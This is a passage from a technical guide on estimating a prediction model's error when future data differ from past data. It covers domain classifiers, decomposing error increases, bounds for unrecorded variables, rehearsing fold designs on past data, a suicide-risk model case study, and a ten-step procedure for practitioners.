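A simple way to use cases from the new setting is to mix them with the old ones and train a classifier to tell the two apart by their inputs. If its AUC on held-out cases is near 0.5, the recorded inputs look much the same in both settings. If it is near 1, few of the old cases resemble the new ones. The inputs the classifier relies on show what has changed.

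The analyst can run the same test on a fold design by training a classifier to separate the validation cases from the training cases. If its AUC is 0.55, while a classifier separating old from new cases reaches 0.90, the validation cases probably differ too little from the training cases. Similar AUCs would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the two differences may involve different inputs.

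An invented example shows how much an analyst without outcome data can learn about how changed inputs affect the error. Suppose there are two kinds of cases.

| Kind of case | Share of old cases | Share of new cases | Error rate, old | Error rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 30% | 35% |

The overall error rate is 14% on the old cases and 27% on the new ones. Before any new outcomes arrive, the analyst knows everything in the table except the last column. Reweighting the old error rates to the new mix of cases gives 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. The analyst can therefore predict 8 of the 13 percentage points of increase from the unlabeled cases. The other 5 come from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and the analyst needs new outcomes to find them.

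A few hundred outcomes may be enough to detect a 5-point gap in error rate. With 300 labeled new cases, an error rate of 27% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so that gap would be about two standard errors.

In real data, some inputs may occur in only one of the two settings, and then nobody can compare the relation there. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by making the comparison on a shared population. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the inputs among old and new cases, the shared density is

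$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high only where both are high. They then split the increase in error into three parts:

1. The old error rates on the shared population minus the old error rates on the old population. This part is large if hard but familiar cases have become more common.
2. The new error rates minus the old ones, both on the shared population. This is the change in the relation between inputs and outcome.
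3. The new error rates on the new population minus the new error rates on the shared one. This part is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

In the invented example, the shared population is 64% easy and 36% hard, and the three parts are 3.2, 5.0 and 4.8 points. The first and third add up to the 8 points that came from the changed mix.

The weights for this calculation come from the classifier that separates old cases from new ones. With equal numbers of old and new cases, an old case gets a weight proportional to its probability of being new, and a new case gets one proportional to its probability of being old. A probability can't exceed 1, so these weights avoid the extreme values that make ordinary importance weights unstable. The method still needs some outcomes from the new setting, because the second and third parts involve the new error rates.

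Cai and colleagues motivate the method with a model that used census data to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs. It was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may have dropped because Maryland has more people from groups that are hard to predict, because people with the same characteristics are more or less likely to work there, or because it has groups that were rare in West Virginia.

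Each explanation calls for a different change to the validation. If familiar cases have only become more or less common, weighting them can correct the estimate. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, validation needs to hold out whole groups. If some cases have no counterpart in the old data, validation requires new data.

An analyst who has no outcomes for the new cases can still try to put an upper limit on the model's error rate there. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) train a second classifier to agree with the model on old cases and to disagree with it as often as possible on new cases that don't resemble old ones. The more often it disagrees, the more the model's answers there depend on guesses that the old data do not settle. Suppose the model errs on 5% of old cases, and the second classifier disagrees with it on 2% of old cases and 20% of new ones. The limit on the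 new error rate is then 5% + 20% − 2% = 23%, plus about 4 points for sampling error if there are 5,000 cases of each kind. This assumes that the same rule determines the correct label in both settings, so the limit may fail if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. It also assumes that the true labels disagree with the model no more than the second classifier does.

### Variables that nobody recorded

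A classifier can compare only the recorded inputs. If an unrecorded variable changes, such as how hard laboratories stirred their samples in the drug release studies, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome appears to change, and no amount of unlabeled data will reveal this.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derive a limit on the error that such variables can cause. They developed it for models that work with text, where the missing information may be who wrote a text, or details that the model's numerical representation has lost. They start from an estimate adjusted for the recorded inputs, such as the 22% above, and add a margin:

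$$\text{worst-case error} = \text{adjusted estimate} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

The analyst can calculate two of the quantities from the data:

- σ is the typical size of the variation in the loss that the recorded inputs don't explain. In the example with easy and hard cases it is 0.34.
- ν is the root mean square of the importance weights. The weights in the example are 0.5 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones, which gives 1.41. (ν² is the sample size divided by the effective sample size, so unequal weights widen the margin.)

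The other three describe the missing variables:

- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variation in the loss that the missing variables would explain.
- $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which the average squared weight would rise if the weights took the missing variables into account.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how closely the two effects go together.

Suppose that the missing variables would explain 10% of the remaining variation and raise the average squared weight by 10%, and that ρ is 1. The margin is then 0.1 × 0.34 × 1.41, or 4.8 points. Adding it to the adjusted estimate of 22% gives a worst-case error of 26.8%. The actual error was 27%, so missing variables only slightly stronger than these could account for the whole gap between the estimate and the actual error.

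The data do not determine $C_Y$, $C_D$ or ρ, because these describe variables that nobody recorded. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with the observed data. An analyst might leave out a recorded input, see how much the estimate changes, and assume that the missing variables are no stronger than that input. This is a reasonable starting point, but an important variable may be missing because nobody thought of it. If labels from the new setting become available, the analyst can calculate how strong the missing variables would have to be to explain the actual error.

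### Rehearsing a design on past data

Another way to choose between fold designs is to treat part of the past as the future and see which design would have predicted the result:

1. Set aside one past group, or everything after some past date.
2. Estimate the model's error on the remaining data with each candidate design.
3. Train the model on all the remaining data and measure its error on the part set aside.
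4. Repeat with other groups or dates.
5. Compare the estimates of each design with the actual errors.

Hierarchical cross-validation did this for the blood test with three sets of studies, and the electrocardiogram researchers did it with five sources. The last step should be to consider both the average and the spread of a design's errors. For logistic regression on electrocardiograms, leaving out whole sources brought the average error close to zero, but the typical size of a single error, which combines the average and the spread, fell only from about 0.06 to 0.045.

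Comparing designs by rehearsal takes many groups. If two designs are equally good, there is still a 25% chance that one of them comes closer to the truth in all of three rehearsals, and about a 6% chance in all of five. Each rehearsal also sets aside a group, which leaves fewer for cross-validation. With three centers, setting one aside leaves two, so leave-one-center-out trains on only one center at a time.

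Rehearsals over time are often easier because each past period can take a turn as the future. Baranovski suggests choosing the rate at which fold weights decay with age by checking how each rate would have done at earlier deployments. Trying more rates makes it more likely that one will look best by luck, but with five candidate models, trying ten rates instead of one raises the noise terms in Baranovski's bound by only about a fifth at 95% confidence. An analyst who wants to report the accuracy of a design chosen by rehearsal should check it on a group or period that played no part in the choice.

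Rehearsals identify the design that best predicted past shifts, so they help only if the next shift resembles those. The analyst could test this assumption by checking whether rehearsals in earlier years would have led to the right design for later ones. But that check also assumes that the future will resemble the past, as would any further check.

Rehearsals can miss a change that comes later. In the wage data, education replaced sex as the best predictor in 1983, and rehearsals before then would probably have found little difference between the ways of weighting the folds when samples were large. Keevers describes a better-known failure, Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from internet searches. It predicted outbreaks accurately for several years, then suddenly got their timing and size wrong. Rehearsals during the accurate years would have given no reason to doubt it.

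Rehearsals also can't reproduce changes that the model itself causes, such as chemists making different compounds because of its predictions.

### When random folds were good enough

Some future data differ from past data in ways that barely affect the model. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared performance estimates made from past data with results on later patients, using 13.4 million mental health visits at seven US health systems.

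Coley and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether a patient would die by suicide within 90 days of a visit. They trained on 9.6 million visits from 2009 to September 2014 and tested on 3.8 million visits from January 2015 to September 2017. Because of the three-month gap, the 90-day follow-up for every training visit ended before the test visits began. Patients died by suicide within 90 days of 2,318 training visits and 710 test visits.

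They estimated the model's performance with 5-fold cross-validation. The folds were random groups of people, with all of a person's visits in the same fold, according to the thesis behind the study, Liao's *Comparing Internal Validation Methods for a Random Forest Prediction Model* (2020). The alternative was a bootstrap correction. This trains models on samples drawn with replacement from the data, measures how much better each model does on its own sample than on the full data, and subtracts the average difference from the final model's score on its training data.

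The last two rows of the results table are for visits with risk scores above the 90th percentile of scores in the earlier data. The model would flag these visits for attention.

| Measure | Cross-validation | Bootstrap correction | Later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.811 |
| Share of visits before a suicide that the model flagged | 50.5% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Visits followed by suicide, per 100,000 flagged | 120 | 152 | 91 |

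(The published article gives the last row as 12.0, 15.2 and 9.1 per 100,000, but the number of suicides and the figures in Liao's thesis show that the rates are ten times higher.)

Random folds of people were good enough to estimate the AUC and the share of high-risk visits that the model would catch. The small drop in AUC is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the later visits runs from 0.768 to 0.849. The bootstrap correction was much too optimistic because each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original observations, and the researchers tested each model on the full data, which included many cases it had trained on. Here that overlap caused more error than the changes over time did.

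Between the early and late visits, the share by patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, rose from 4.2% to 11.0%, and the share with a recent depression questionnaire on record rose from 13.5% to 43.3%. A classifier could probably have separated the early visits from the late ones fairly easily, yet the model ranked patients almost as well as before. A detectable shift is therefore not enough reason to abandon random folds.

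Random folds overstated by about a third how many of the flagged visits would precede a suicide. The main reason is that the outcome became less common, with the suicide rate falling from 24 to 19 per 100,000 visits. Multiplying the cross-validated figure of 120 by the ratio of the new rate to the old gives 94, close to the actual 91. No validation design could have obtained the new rate from the old data, but a health system that tracks its suicide rate could have made most of the correction.

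Coley and colleagues did not leave out whole health systems, so their good results in the same seven systems do not show that random folds would have been enough for an eighth. They also did not compare cross-validation with a time split within the earlier data.

The study also shows why the analyst should count people instead of visits. Liao resampled visits to calculate the interval for the AUC on the later data and got 0.795 to 0.824. Coley and colleagues resampled people for the same AUC of 0.811, and their interval was nearly three times as wide. One suicide can follow several visits by the same person, so the 710 visits represent fewer than 710 deaths.

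### A procedure for practitioners

The steps below combine the advice and results above. Each is marked as resting mainly on facts, calculation or judgment.

1. State what the model's predictions will be used to decide, and whose errors count. Choose between an average over cases, people or places, the spread between groups, and the worst group. (Judgment)
2. Find out from the people who will use the model what will be new: the cases, the people, the sites or the period. Ask also what information they will have at the moment of prediction, and how long outcomes take to arrive. (Facts)
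3. List every other way in which future cases may differ from past ones, and mark those that could make prediction harder or easier. Include variables that nobody recorded. (Judgment, and the step on which the result depends most)
4. Count the groups at the level that will be new. If there are only three or four, plan to report each one separately and make no claim about groups in general. (Calculation)
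5. If unlabeled cases from the new setting are available, train a classifier to separate them from the old cases, and see which inputs differ. (Calculation)
6. Build folds that hold out the new unit, with the right distance or delay. Put near relatives, such as two arms of one trial, in the same fold. Repeat every step of model building inside each training set. (Calculation, though deciding what counts as a near relative is a judgment)
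7. If the folds contain every kind of case that deployment will bring, but in the wrong proportions, weight the errors and report the effective sample size. If some kinds are missing, say which, and don't rely on weights to replace them. (Calculation)
8. Rehearse the design on past groups or dates, alongside random folds and at least one other design. If random folds predict the past results equally well, use them, because they are usually more stable. (Calculation, with the judgment that the next shift will resemble past ones)
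9. Report the score from the chosen design next to the score from random folds, with the result for each group and a list of the expected changes that the folds did not imitate. (Facts)
10. Collect outcomes for the first few hundred cases in deployment and compare the error with the estimate. If the two differ, work out how much of the gap comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation, and revise the list from step 3. (Calculation)
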